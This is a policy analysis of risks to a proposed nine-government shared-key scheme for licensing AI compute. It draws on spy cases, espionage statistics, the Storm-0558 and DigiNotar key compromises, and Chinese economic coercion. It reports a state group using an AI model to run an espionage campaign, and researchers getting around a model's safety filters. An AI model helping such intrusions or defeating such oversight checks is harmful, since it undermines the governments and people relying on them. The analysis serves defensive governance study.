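Herman Simm ran the security department of Estonia's defence ministry, which was responsible for protecting NATO's secrets in the country. He spied for Russia from 1995 until his arrest in September 2008, and gave away NATO documents and details of how Estonia guarded them. In a shared-key scheme, someone in his position would probably decide who could work in the signing office. Heinz Felfe also spied from a senior security post. He was already working for the KGB when he joined West Germany's foreign intelligence organisation in 1951, and he rose to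 lead its counter-espionage against the Soviet Union. He told Moscow about operations and agents he was supposed to protect.

Kim Philby's case shows how a spy inside an allied government can suppress a warning. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, he joined Britain's MI6 in 1940, and by 1944 he headed its section for countering Soviet espionage. In 1945 a Soviet officer in Istanbul, Konstantin Volkov, offered to identify Soviet agents in London. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who told Moscow, and Soviet officers took Volkov away before he could defect.

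Spies have held comparable jobs in the US government. Aldrich Ames led the CIA's counter-intelligence branch for Soviet operations when he began selling names in 1985, and the Soviets executed at least ten of the agents he exposed. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counter-intelligence officer, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001 and betrayed agents, surveillance methods and plans for keeping the government running in a nuclear war.

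In Canada, Cameron Ortis became head of the federal police's national intelligence centre. A jury convicted him in November 2023 of leaking secrets in 2015 to men whom the police and their allies were investigating. Prosecutors did not show that he worked for a foreign state, but someone willing to sell secrets to criminals could presumably have sold them to a government.

Other spies had no authority over security but used the systems in their work. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team that joined the American atomic bomb project, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. From 1977 to 1989, Rainer Rupp, an economist at NATO headquarters in Brussels, gave East Germany strategy papers and the alliance's assessments of Warsaw Pact forces. Jeffrey Delisle, a junior Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and sold reports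 for the next four and a half years. He took many of them from a network that Canada shares with the other Five Eyes countries, so he could expose the secrets of five of MacAskill's nine founding members.

Carsten Linke, an officer in Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, went on trial in Berlin in December 2023. Prosecutors accused him of selling secret files to Russia's FSB for hundreds of thousands of euros in the autumn of 2022. German press reports said he had just taken over a unit that vets BND staff.

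A spy close to decision-makers would also be useful to an attacker, even without access to the key. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who worked for the Soviets from the mid-1930s, served at the Washington embassy from 1944 to 1948, where he saw messages between the British and American leaders and papers on atomic policy. Günter Guillaume, an East German officer posing as a refugee, joined the West German chancellor's office in 1970 and became a personal aide to Willy Brandt. Someone in such a post could tell an attacker which governments meant to sign and which were wavering. The attacker could then work out when a single captured key would be enough.

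Guillaume's case also suggests that an ally may not tell the others what it knows. West German investigators suspected him by May 1973 but left him in place for nearly a year to gather evidence. That summer he went on holiday to Norway with Brandt and handled the chancellor's secret telegrams. A government that did the same with a suspect in its signing office would knowingly leave a compromised key in use.

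### How long it took to find them

Each figure in the table is the calendar year a person was exposed minus the calendar year they began spying from inside a government or alliance post, so it can be off by almost a year.

| Spy | Post | Began | Exposed | Years | What led to the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Atomic research, Britain and US | 1941 | 1950 | 9 | Soviet telegrams that codebreakers deciphered |
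| Maclean | British Foreign Office | 1935 | 1951 | 16 | Soviet telegrams that codebreakers deciphered |
| Philby | MI6 | 1940 | 1951 | 11 | Maclean's flight to Moscow; Philby confessed only in 1963 |
| Felfe | West German intelligence | 1951 | 1961 | 10 | A Polish defector |
| Walker | US Navy | 1967 | 1985 | 18 | His former wife |
| Guillaume | West German chancellor's office | 1970 | 1974 | 4 | Family greetings in old East German radio messages |
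| Rupp | NATO headquarters | 1977 | 1993 | 16 | East German files and former officers |
| Hanssen | FBI | 1979 | 2001 | 22 | A KGB file that the FBI bought |
| Ames | CIA | 1985 | 1994 | 9 | A joint CIA and FBI search that included his bank records |
| Simm | Estonian defence ministry | 1995 | 2008 | 13 | A lead from abroad; accounts differ on its source |
| Delisle | Canadian naval intelligence | 2007 | 2012 | 5 | A warning from the FBI |
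| Ortis | Canadian federal police | 2015 | 2019 | 4 | Secret files on a criminal suspect's laptop |
| Linke (accused) | BND | 2022 | 2022 | under 1 | A partner service that saw BND material in Russian hands |

The median is ten years. Chance played a large part in several of these exposures, and in most of them the decisive lead came from outside the spy's own organisation. Ames is the clearest exception, and the search that found him began because so many American agents had disappeared. A shared system has the advantage that allies can warn each other, as the FBI warned Canada about Delisle. But it would be unwise to count on most keyholders' routine internal checks to find a spy before the next licence renewal.

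Rupp had already stopped spying when police arrested him in 1993. East Germany had collapsed, and its foreign intelligence service had left records behind, including the card indexes known as the Rosenholz files. *Myth and Reality* (2012), an article on East German espionage in Scandinavia, puts the number of cards in the person index at 293,000, and the part now in the Stasi archive lists 133,000 West Germans. The index covers people who interested the service, including targets and contacts, so the figures are not a count of agents. Few countries have been able to search an enemy's files in this way, and this access makes West Germany's history look worse than it would if the files had been destroyed.

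More recent cases vary. In January 2025 a South Korean military court sentenced a civilian employee of the military intelligence command to twenty years for selling China information about undercover agents over several years. In February a British judge sentenced Daniel Khalife, a soldier in the Royal Corps of Signals, for collecting information for Iran between 2019 and 2022. In August a US jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a sailor who had sold ship manuals to China for about a year and a half. The same month, a New Zealand court martial convicted a soldier of trying to spy for a foreign country; the soldier's contact was actually an undercover officer. In September a German court convicted an aide to a member of the European Parliament of working for Chinese intelligence.

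Those verdicts all came in a single year and cover five of the nine countries in MacAskill's proposal. The cases range from a failed first attempt to years of access to the names of secret agents, so a tally of convictions would give equal weight to cases of very different severity.

### What the datasets count

Famous spy cases are a poor guide to how long spying usually lasts, because they are famous partly for having gone on so long. The largest American dataset comes from PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre founded in 1986 because of the Walker case. The version in Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 people. Most were convicted of espionage or a related offence. Others fled, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, but there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to. Researchers coded each case from press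 reports, books and court material, and Herbig sorts the cases by when the spying began.

| | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Over the whole period, 56 of the 209 (27%) spied for five years or more. Nine of the thirteen well-known spies listed above took at least that long to expose. A *D* of ten years, taken from famous spies, would therefore be too high for the typical spy who gets caught.

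Herbig calls the fall in long careers, from 37% to 18%, heartening. Part of the fall must come from how the groups are defined. Somebody who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and a successful spy who began in the 1990s may still be spying. Victor Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador, had secretly served Cuba for more than forty years when the FBI arrested him in December 2023, too late for Herbig's figures. Herbig acknowledges that there are probably other cases that nobody has discovered or made public. As more long-serving spies like Rocha come to light, the share of long careers in every group may rise.

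The figures are more helpful on how spying begins. Herbig could determine how 207 people started, of whom 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Friends or relatives brought in 30 of the recruits, as happened in Walker's ring. A keyholding government could therefore face a traitor even if no foreign service had targeted its signing office. Of those who began spying after 1990, 44% held no current security clearance, and some got what they wanted through theft or accomplices. Vetting the key custodians would therefore leave out people such as cleaners and equipment suppliers.

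Comparable work on Europe is newer. *Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) follows the method of the American studies to analyse convictions from 2010 to 2021 for spying against European members of NATO or the EU. Russia was by far the main instigator. The cases cluster in Northern Europe, while laws and court outcomes differ between countries. Michael Jonsson's earlier study with Jakob Gustafsson, described by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (2022), covered 62 people in publicly known cases, 42 of whom were convicted. Jonsson called these cases "the tip of an iceberg".

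The same agency has since extended the count to 70 people convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the agency's researchers combined open sources with interviews of prosecutors and journalists. According to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, Russia was behind 47 of the cases and China, which ranked second, was behind six. A third of the people worked with someone else, such as a partner or colleague.

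The most common way of gathering information was to photograph things, from parliament buildings to shipments of military equipment. Some of those convicted did one limited job for an employer who, in the researchers' view, did not care whether they got caught. A case of someone photographing a military convoy for cash is almost no evidence of whether a foreign service could reach the custodian of a key. The American data also mix different acts, because Herbig includes press leaks and illegal exports. Classic espionage, in which a person passes protected national security information to a foreign government, made up 94% of the earliest group and 78% of the latest.

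### Why convictions cannot rank allies

To appear in a dataset of convictions, a spy must first exist, then be caught, then stand trial and lose. For any country,

convictions = number of spies × share caught × share of those caught who are convicted

Suppose one ally has twenty spies in its government and catches twelve, while another has forty and catches four. If both convict everyone they catch, the first has three times as many convictions but only eight spies left, compared with thirty-six in the second. Ranking them by convictions would make the more dangerous ally look safer, an error statisticians call detection bias.

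Estonia is the standard example of an ally that convicts Russian spies. *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019), published by the Tallinn think tank ICDS, counts 20 such convictions there since 2009 and contrasts them with the very few that followed large Russian intelligence failures in the United States, Britain and elsewhere in NATO. Estonia has about 1.3 million people. At the same rate per person, Germany would have convicted about 1,250 Russian spies in that decade. ICDS credits Estonia's results to suitable laws, skilled investigators and the will to prosecute. In *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (2024), the journalist Helen Fitzwilliam likewise contrasts the boldness of Finland and the Baltic states with the reticence of other Europeans.

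*Baltic Governments Respond to Growing Russian Spy Threat*, published by eesti.ca, offers another explanation, which is that the Baltic states may catch more Russian spies because Russia sends more of them there. Saar (2026), in *Recruitment begins at the border*, reports that Estonia's security service detained at least eight people working for Russian intelligence over the past year, the most on record. Many had ordinary reasons to cross the Russian border, and several were dual citizens with family or work on the other side. New Zealand has no border with Russia. Both explanations are probably true, and the convictions alone do not show how much each contributes.

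Even a country that is good at catching spies can miss one for years. Fitzwilliam describes Viacheslav Morozov, a professor at Estonia's most prestigious university, who had spied for Moscow for fourteen years. Simm went undetected in the defence ministry for thirteen. Estonia's record could be evidence of unusually good security or of unusually deep penetration, and a single conviction is just as ambiguous. Gräsberg (2026) reports in *Efter spiondomen* that when a Swedish court convicted a man of attempted espionage in July 2026, the prosecutor presented the result as proof of the security service's ability, though a critic could as easily have asked how many other spies remained undetected.

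The last term in the formula depends on law and politics. For decades after 1945 Japan had no general law against espionage, so a low count there would be weak evidence that spying was rare. In September 2025 British prosecutors dropped a case against two men accused of spying for China in Parliament because they lacked evidence that the government had regarded China as a threat to national security at the time. Both men denied the accusation. Some governments prefer to expel a foreign officer or let an official retire quietly rather than prosecute. These datasets do not measure the theft of keys through computer networks or count governments that pass secrets on as a matter of policy.

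A base rate gives only a crude estimate of the risk that a spy has compromised the signing office. About 37 of the Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015 held a clearance, or roughly 1.4 a year, and around four million Americans had clearances in 2015. The chance that a given clearance holder begins spying in any year is therefore about one in 2.8 million. If the office has ten custodians and a spy goes undetected for ten years, the chance that it is compromised at a given moment would be about one in 28,000.

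This estimate is almost certainly far too low. It counts only spies who were caught, and it makes no allowance for a foreign service being more interested in someone who holds a key that can stop the host's AI programme than in an ordinary clerk with a clearance.

Starting from the sensitive posts gives a much higher estimate. If the anti-Soviet section of MI6 or Felfe's department is the right comparison, an enemy might control a signing office for ten years out of fifty, the same 20% as for the careless ally. But we remember those offices because they had a spy in charge, so this estimate is probably too high. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than five thousand, far more than any plausible difference between Canada and the Netherlands, for example. I don't think anyone can defend a separate probability for each country on evidence like this.

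Security varies between allies, which differ in their laws, in how many foreign agents they face and in how willing they are to look for spies. Fitzwilliam's reporting and Jonsson's data both support this. But security also changes over time within a single government, and one of its agencies can be much worse than another. The United States caught 39% of its would-be spies from the 1980s before they passed anything, but it was also losing its naval keys to Walker for most of the first half of that decade.

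When nobody knows how secure the keyholders are, requiring six of nine to approve is much easier to justify than requiring all nine. If keyholders are compromised independently, the chance of a wrongful block under unanimity is 0.03% when each has a one in 28,000 chance of compromise, and 87% when each has a 20% chance. With a threshold of six, the chance of a wrongful block is negligible at the low figure and about 9% at the high one, and the chance of a wrongful authorisation by an outsider is at most 0.3%.

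## Stealing keys through computer networks

A foreign intelligence service can also break into a signing office's computers from abroad, without recruiting anyone. The intruders seldom stand trial, so the evidence comes from inquiries into individual break-ins. Such inquiries are far fewer than spy convictions, but two deal with the misuse of a signing key.

### Where the key would be

A government would probably keep its key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that creates the key, signs with it and never releases it. Banks and certificate issuers already use these modules. A signing office could connect the module to its network, so servers can send it documents at any hour, or keep it offline in a vault and carry documents to it. A monthly licence would need only twelve signatures a year, and approvals for individual training runs might add a few dozen, so an offline module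 would be slow but workable.

An intruder's gains depend on how far the break-in goes. Someone who copies the key can sign anything, anywhere, until the chips stop accepting that key, and the signing office will have no record of it. Someone who can't copy the key may still use it by sending documents to the module from a computer inside the office. The office can end this by expelling the intruder, but any licence already signed stays valid until it expires. Someone who can only read what arrives for signature can't sign anything, but learns which runs are coming up, what the developer has disclosed about them and possibly how the government means to vote.

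A hardware security module protects a key well against copying. It protects much less well against an intruder who uses the key without removing it from the module, and it does not hide the documents.

### A copied key: Storm-0558

On 15 June 2023, security staff at the US State Department noticed unusual access to the department's email. The next day an alert they had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, went off. It had produced false alarms before, but they investigated anyway and called Microsoft, which ran the mail service. By 26 June Microsoft had worked out that the intruders were forging login tokens, the digital passes that admit a user to a mailbox, and signing them with a genuine Microsoft key.

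The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts around the world, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It had access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

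Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped altogether in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning that an old key was still valid. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in the software that checked tokens, it also worked for government and company mailboxes.

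When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Its investigators had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 the company had told the public that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the statement. Microsoft also suspects the theft is connected to an earlier break-in, between April and August 2021, when Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through the account of an engineer from a company Microsoft had recently bought. If the group took the key then, it had a working copy for about two years before the first known use.

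The estimate pᵢ ≈ r × D works for stolen keys as well as for spies, where *D* is how long a stolen copy stays useful. A thief who copies a key at a random point in its life can use it for half that life on average. Microsoft's key was valid for about seven years, so *D* would be three and a half years. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the chance that somebody holds a working copy at a given moment is about 3.5%. Replacing the key every month, which the Board gives as an example of good practice, would cut that to about 0.04%.

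Replacing keys frequently has limits. An intruder still in the network when the new key arrives may be able to take that one too. Each replacement also changes the list of signers in the chips, which gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the list.

The Board recommended isolated key storage, with hardware security modules where feasible, but accepted that the modules may not suit every service at Microsoft's scale. A cloud company has to sign logins around the clock for more than a billion customers. A keyholder that signs a few dozen documents a year doesn't face that constraint, so the risk to a well-run offline key is probably lower than the Microsoft theft suggests.

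### A key used in place: DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the signed documents a browser uses to check that a website is genuine. It kept its keys in a hardware security module in a physically secure room, on a part of its network with no direct connection to the internet. An intruder still managed to use the keys in 2011. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the intrusion.

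The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June and moved through the office network, reaching the protected part on 1 July. The firewall between the parts of the network had many exceptions. The first attempts to issue a false certificate failed, but one succeeded on 10 July. The intruder eventually controlled all eight certificate servers. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but said their list was incomplete.

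The intruder did this without removing the keys from the module. An employee had to activate a key with a smartcard before it could sign. Some keys were evidently active, because the servers were automatically signing routine lists of cancelled certificates. DigiNotar could not provide records of when its staff had used the smartcards. The smartcard for one service, which handled card payments in shops, had reportedly stayed in a vault the whole time. If so, the intruder could not have signed anything with that service's key, even though the server that used it was compromised.

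DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the damage. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites. For weeks someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, until its contents appeared publicly on 28 August. DigiNotar had kept its logs on the compromised servers, where the intruder altered them. It could no longer tell which of its certificates were genuine, so all the certificates from the affected servers had to be abandoned. The case is at least one real precedent for Petrie and Aarne's worry that a keyholder might be unable to list what a thief had signed.

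Browsers kept a list of trusted issuers, and any issuer on it could vouch for any website, so DigiNotar could vouch for Google's without having any special relationship with Google. This one-of-n approval threshold makes authorisation a weakest-link problem. If there were a hundred issuers, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise, the chance that an attacker controlled at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, regardless of Google's own precautions.

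AI compute would have the same weakness wherever a single government could renew an operating licence or extend a ruleset, because an attacker could do either with only the careless ally's key.

Discovering a break-in also does damage. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla stopped trusting every DigiNotar certificate, which put the company out of business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. If the members of a six-of-nine scheme cancelled a compromised government's key, they would still need six signatures but have only eight keyholders. An attacker could then block a run with three of the remaining keys, rather than four of the original nine. This weakness would last until the government had a new key, even if the intruder had never signed anything.

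Both thefts were discovered where the false signatures were used. Microsoft learned of its stolen key from a customer, who could see the relevant log only because it had paid for a premium service. The false Google certificate was found on the public internet. With AI compute, the signatures would be used on chips in the host country's data centres, so an ally could detect a forgery only if it received a reliable record of every approval the chips had accepted. A leader in the host country who was using a stolen Dutch key would be unlikely to volunteer that record to the Dutch government.

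### Break-ins at two allied defence ministries

Even if a key is kept offline, officials use ordinary government networks to receive requests, read technical assessments and discuss how to vote. Chinese hackers have broken into the defence ministry networks of Japan and the Netherlands, both of which are on MacAskill's list of founding members.

The Japanese case is more serious but less certain. In autumn 2020 the US National Security Agency (NSA) found Chinese military hackers in Japan's classified defence networks, according to a Washington Post investigation that Arab News summarised in 2023. The Japan Times (2023) reported that former US officials told the Post the hackers had "deep, persistent access" and were after plans, capabilities and assessments of military weaknesses. The head of the NSA and the deputy national security adviser flew to Tokyo to warn the defence minister and then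 the prime minister, according to Radio Free Asia's *Tokyo downplays US report of Chinese military hack on Japan*. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers reportedly breached Japan's classified defense systems* gives the only indication of how long the hacking lasted, saying that it began under the Trump administration and continued under Biden. If that is right, the hackers stayed, or came back, after the Americans had found them.

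Most of this account comes from anonymous officials. Japan's defence minister said Tokyo had not confirmed a leak of top secret information, which falls short of denying the break-in. Nearly three years after the discovery, US officials still thought the networks were not secure enough and said this could hold back intelligence sharing.

On 6 February 2024, the Dutch defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, told parliament in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2024) that military intelligence had found advanced Chinese malware and held a Chinese state actor responsible. The hackers had entered a ministry network in 2023 through a flaw in a FortiGate device, a common type of firewall. According to Rappler, about 50 people used the network for unclassified research. The Record's *Dutch intelligence finds Chinese hackers spying on secret Defence Ministry network* adds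 that the hackers took a list of user accounts, and that the damage was limited because the network was separate from the rest of the ministry.

The Dutch services kept investigating and found a far larger campaign, which the country's National Cyber Security Centre described later that year in *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices*. The same state actor had broken into at least 20,000 FortiGate devices worldwide in 2022 and 2023, and its targets included dozens of Western governments. It had known about the flaw for at least two months before it was disclosed and compromised 14,000 of the devices in that period, so even a ministry that installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed. The hackers infected the targets that interested them most with malware that survived later updates, and the Dutch services thought the hackers might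 still have access to many victims.

Dozens of governments had the same equipment at the edge of their networks, and one unpublished flaw exposed them all at once. This is the best evidence so far that common-cause compromise is a realistic worry. A supplier can also be the common cause. The Cyber Safety Review Board links Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, whose SecurID devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. If nine governments bought their modules from one company that kept copies of the keys or could install new software on the modules, an attacker might need to break into only that company.

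Publicly known intrusions, like spy convictions, are a poor guide to which allies are careless. The Dutch case is well known because the Netherlands found the malware, told its partners and published a technical report. Most of the other governments the campaign targeted remain unnamed.

### What AI has changed

All these break-ins happened before AI systems could do much of the work. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. People stepped in for only a handful of decisions, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

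The models have since become much better at finding the flaws that such campaigns need. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced that April, found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all the flaws without human guidance, and the software's maintainers have since fixed the ones in these three examples.

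*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos also found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a US government test. By November 2026, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was warning that AI was industrialising attacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw (Euronews, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency*, 2026).

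When governments share keys, an attacker with a model like Mythos can expect more common-cause compromises as well as more separate ones. If all nine signing offices use the same major operating system, a flaw in it could expose them all.

Old types of key are another risk. More than a decade ago, standards bodies withdrew approval of 1024-bit RSA keys, once common for signatures, because the keys had become too weak. Chips that stay in use for years must therefore be able to stop accepting a whole type of key.

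### Whether smaller allies can buy the same protection

The same models can find flaws for defenders to fix, but governments have not had equal access to them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to eleven American partners and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By June 2026, roughly 200 organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model early, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes, but EU institutions could not. The Next Web reported that no European institution could see Mythos's findings, and that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems European banks and governments use every day.

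In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after researchers got around Fable 5's safety filters. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 companies and institutions, which The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) describes as American. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesperson said on 10 September, more than two months later, that Anthropic had given ENISA access to the model. Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for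 one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, so the gap may be narrowing.

The delay matters most for software that a government wrote itself. When an American company uses Mythos to fix a flaw in a widely used operating system, a ministry in Wellington can install the same update as the Pentagon. This is close to Hirshleifer's best-shot case, in which the most capable defender protects everyone, although governments that install updates slowly are more exposed as attackers get faster. No outside company fixes a government's own software, such as the system that sends documents to its signing module, so the government has to get a model, run it on the code and employ people who can fix the flaws it finds.

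A smaller ally can therefore buy much of what protects the key itself. Hardware security modules are sold commercially, a vault costs little relative to a defence budget, and DigiNotar failed because it connected its module to a poorly defended network and left keys active. The ability to detect intruders is harder to buy. Even Japan, one of the world's largest economies, apparently learned from the NSA that hackers were in its classified networks. ENISA's 2026 index put the average cybersecurity maturity of EU members at 71.53 out of 100, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026), but we can infer little from an average about the weakest member, and nothing about how well any member would guard a signing key.

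Giving every keyholder the same equipment, however good, creates a shared risk. In the earlier example with a threshold of six of nine, reducing the careless ally's risk from 20% to 2% lowers the chance of a wrongful block by about one in 14,000. If all nine governments use the same module to achieve this, the gain is lost once the probability of a flaw that exposes every key exceeds about one in 14,000. Helping the weaker allies buy good modules from different makers avoids most of this problem but costs more.

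Relying on American AI for defence is more awkward, because the lock is partly meant to restrain the American government. That government showed in June that it can cut off foreign users, and its agencies have tested Mythos for espionage as well as defence, as Stanciuc reports. An ally that used such a model to check its signing system might be giving the host a list of the system's flaws. ENISA and Anthropic negotiated over a similar question, how much access the company itself would have to EU systems. ENISA also has access to OpenAI's models, so it has a second supplier if Anthropic withdraws, but OpenAI is American too.

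## Coercion and political capture of a keyholding government

A government can guard its key perfectly and still use it as an attacker wants. If a rival state threatens to cut off a keyholder's imports unless the keyholder stops approving training runs, the cabinet may give in and tell its loyal custodians not to sign the next request. If the attacker wants a signature instead, the custodians sign as usual, and the chips accept the signature because they can check who signed a document but not why. An audit of the signing office would find nothing wrong, because nobody copied the key, the log is complete, and the minister who gave the order had the authority to give it. Replacing the key wouldn't help, since the same government would hold the new one.

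### What the attacker weighs

An attacker that is thinking of threatening a keyholder has to estimate the value of the signature or refusal it wants (*V*), its own cost if it carries out the threat (*C*), and the chance that the government yields (*q*). If it acts only when the government refuses, the threat pays on average when

q × V > (1 − q) × C

so *q* must be greater than C / (V + C). If the prize is worth four times the cost, the attacker needs a 20% chance of success. If it is worth twenty times the cost, just under 5% is enough. A rival might value stopping the host's largest training run far more than it values the usual objects of economic pressure, so it could find a threat worthwhile even if it expected to fail.

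The government yields if it expects the threatened measures to hurt more than the concession would, counting the anger of voters and other keyholders if they found out. It must also consider what the attacker will ask for next. In the economist Schwarz's model of blackmail between states, a blackmailer who can take steps that merely risk a disaster can extract repeated concessions, even if the disaster would hurt both sides. Monthly licences would give such an attacker twelve opportunities a year to make demands.

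China, the state that has most often put economic pressure on the likely keyholders, tends to act without threatening first, although the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the power to hurt "is most successful when held in reserve". *Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese economic sanctions from 1990 to 2023, finds that China rarely issues threats beforehand and never officially acknowledged 87% of its sanctions. When the Dalai Lama visited Mongolia in 2002, China restricted traffic across the border for two days and blamed "technical issues" for the halted trains. According to the study, China behaves this way because denial protects it from complaints at the World Trade Organization and action shows more resolve than words. Acting first is more expensive than threatening, because the attacker incurs *C* whether or not the government yields. In the example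 with a prize worth four times the cost, the attacker needs a 25% chance of success instead of 20%.

### Why a usable key invites threats

Being able to comply is a disadvantage when someone is trying to extort you. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) suggests that a person could evade extortion by "breaking the hand that he uses in signing checks". It also mentions a law under which England once severely punished anyone who paid off pirates raiding its coast. Pirates gain little by threatening people who cannot pay, although the law looks cruel to the victims. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks.

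A government that accepts a key exposes itself to coercion over how it uses that key. Under a rule that all nine keyholders must sign, someone could stop an American training run by threatening New Zealand's dairy exports, which is not possible today.

A time lock on the vault would protect a government from a demand to sign immediately, but not from a demand to refuse, because a missing signature has the same effect on the chips whether the government is unable or unwilling to sign. For that case, Schelling advises carrying out the act before anyone makes the threat. A government that has already signed a one-year licence can't be coerced into withholding it during that year, but it also can't withhold it if the host starts to misuse the compute.

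Schelling's other example is the secret ballot, which protects voters from intimidation by leaving them no way to prove how they voted. Separate signatures lack this protection, because anyone with the public keys can see which governments signed. A scheme that concealed the signers would make threats less useful, but it would also remove the record an ally needs to detect a signature forged in its name.

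A government can still be punished for not meeting a demand that it has no power to meet. In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government does not choose the winners and had stressed this to China in advance. China punished Norway for six years anyway, either because it did not accept this explanation or because it wanted to warn other countries.

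### What China's pressure has achieved

*Deny, Deflect, Deter* (Reynolds and Goodman 2023), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the most useful comparison of such cases. It covers eight campaigns of Chinese economic coercion since 2010. Four of the targets (Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada) are among the nine founding members in MacAskill's proposal.

China responded to the Nobel prize by freezing diplomatic contacts with Norway, suspending trade talks and restricting salmon imports. Exporters rerouted much of the salmon through Vietnam. The lost sales were about 0.3% of Norway's annual exports, according to DIIS's *The myths and realities of China's economic coercion*, and total trade with China reached a record in 2015. The two countries restored relations in December 2016 with a joint statement in which Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's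 core interests.

South Korea conceded more. In July 2016 it agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system whose radar China feared could see into its territory. China responded by discouraging tourism to South Korea, restricting South Korean entertainment and, citing fire safety, closing about 90% of Lotte's supermarkets in China. Lotte, which had provided the land for the battery, lost an estimated $1.78 billion, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the dispute reduced the country's growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The battery went into service, but in October 2017 South Korea's government announced that it would add no more THAAD units, stay out of the American missile defence network and not form a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. The next president played down these promises.

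Australia made no comparable concession. After it called for an independent investigation into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China blocked or taxed Australian beef, barley, wine, cotton, timber, lobster and coal. Australian exports to China in the affected sectors fell by about $4 billion in a year, but the exporters found new markets worth $3.3 billion, which left a net loss of under 0.3% of Australia's total exports. China did not restrict iron ore, because Australia supplied more than 60% of China's iron ore imports. Australia joined a new security pact with Britain and the United States in 2021, and China removed most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

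Lithuania angered China in 2021 by letting Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" rather than the customary "Taipei". Lithuania then disappeared from the list of countries in China's customs database. Only 1% of Lithuanian exports went to China, so China also pressed German companies that bought Lithuanian components. Some Europeans called on Vilnius to back down. The president expressed regret over the name, but the government kept it. Lithuanian laser makers lost business to competitors in Germany, France and the Netherlands, just as American coal exporters had gained when China restricted Australian coal. Companies in keyholding countries may likewise profit when another keyholding government is coerced.

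Canada's experience suggests that a keyholding government could face retaliation for acting on the host country's behalf. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, on an American warrant. China then detained two Canadians and cut imports of Canadian canola and pork. It released the men in 2021, when Meng went home. Reynolds and Goodman find that China is notably reluctant to use economic coercion against the United States and often targets a smaller partner instead. A rival unwilling to threaten the United States over a training run might well threaten a keyholder.

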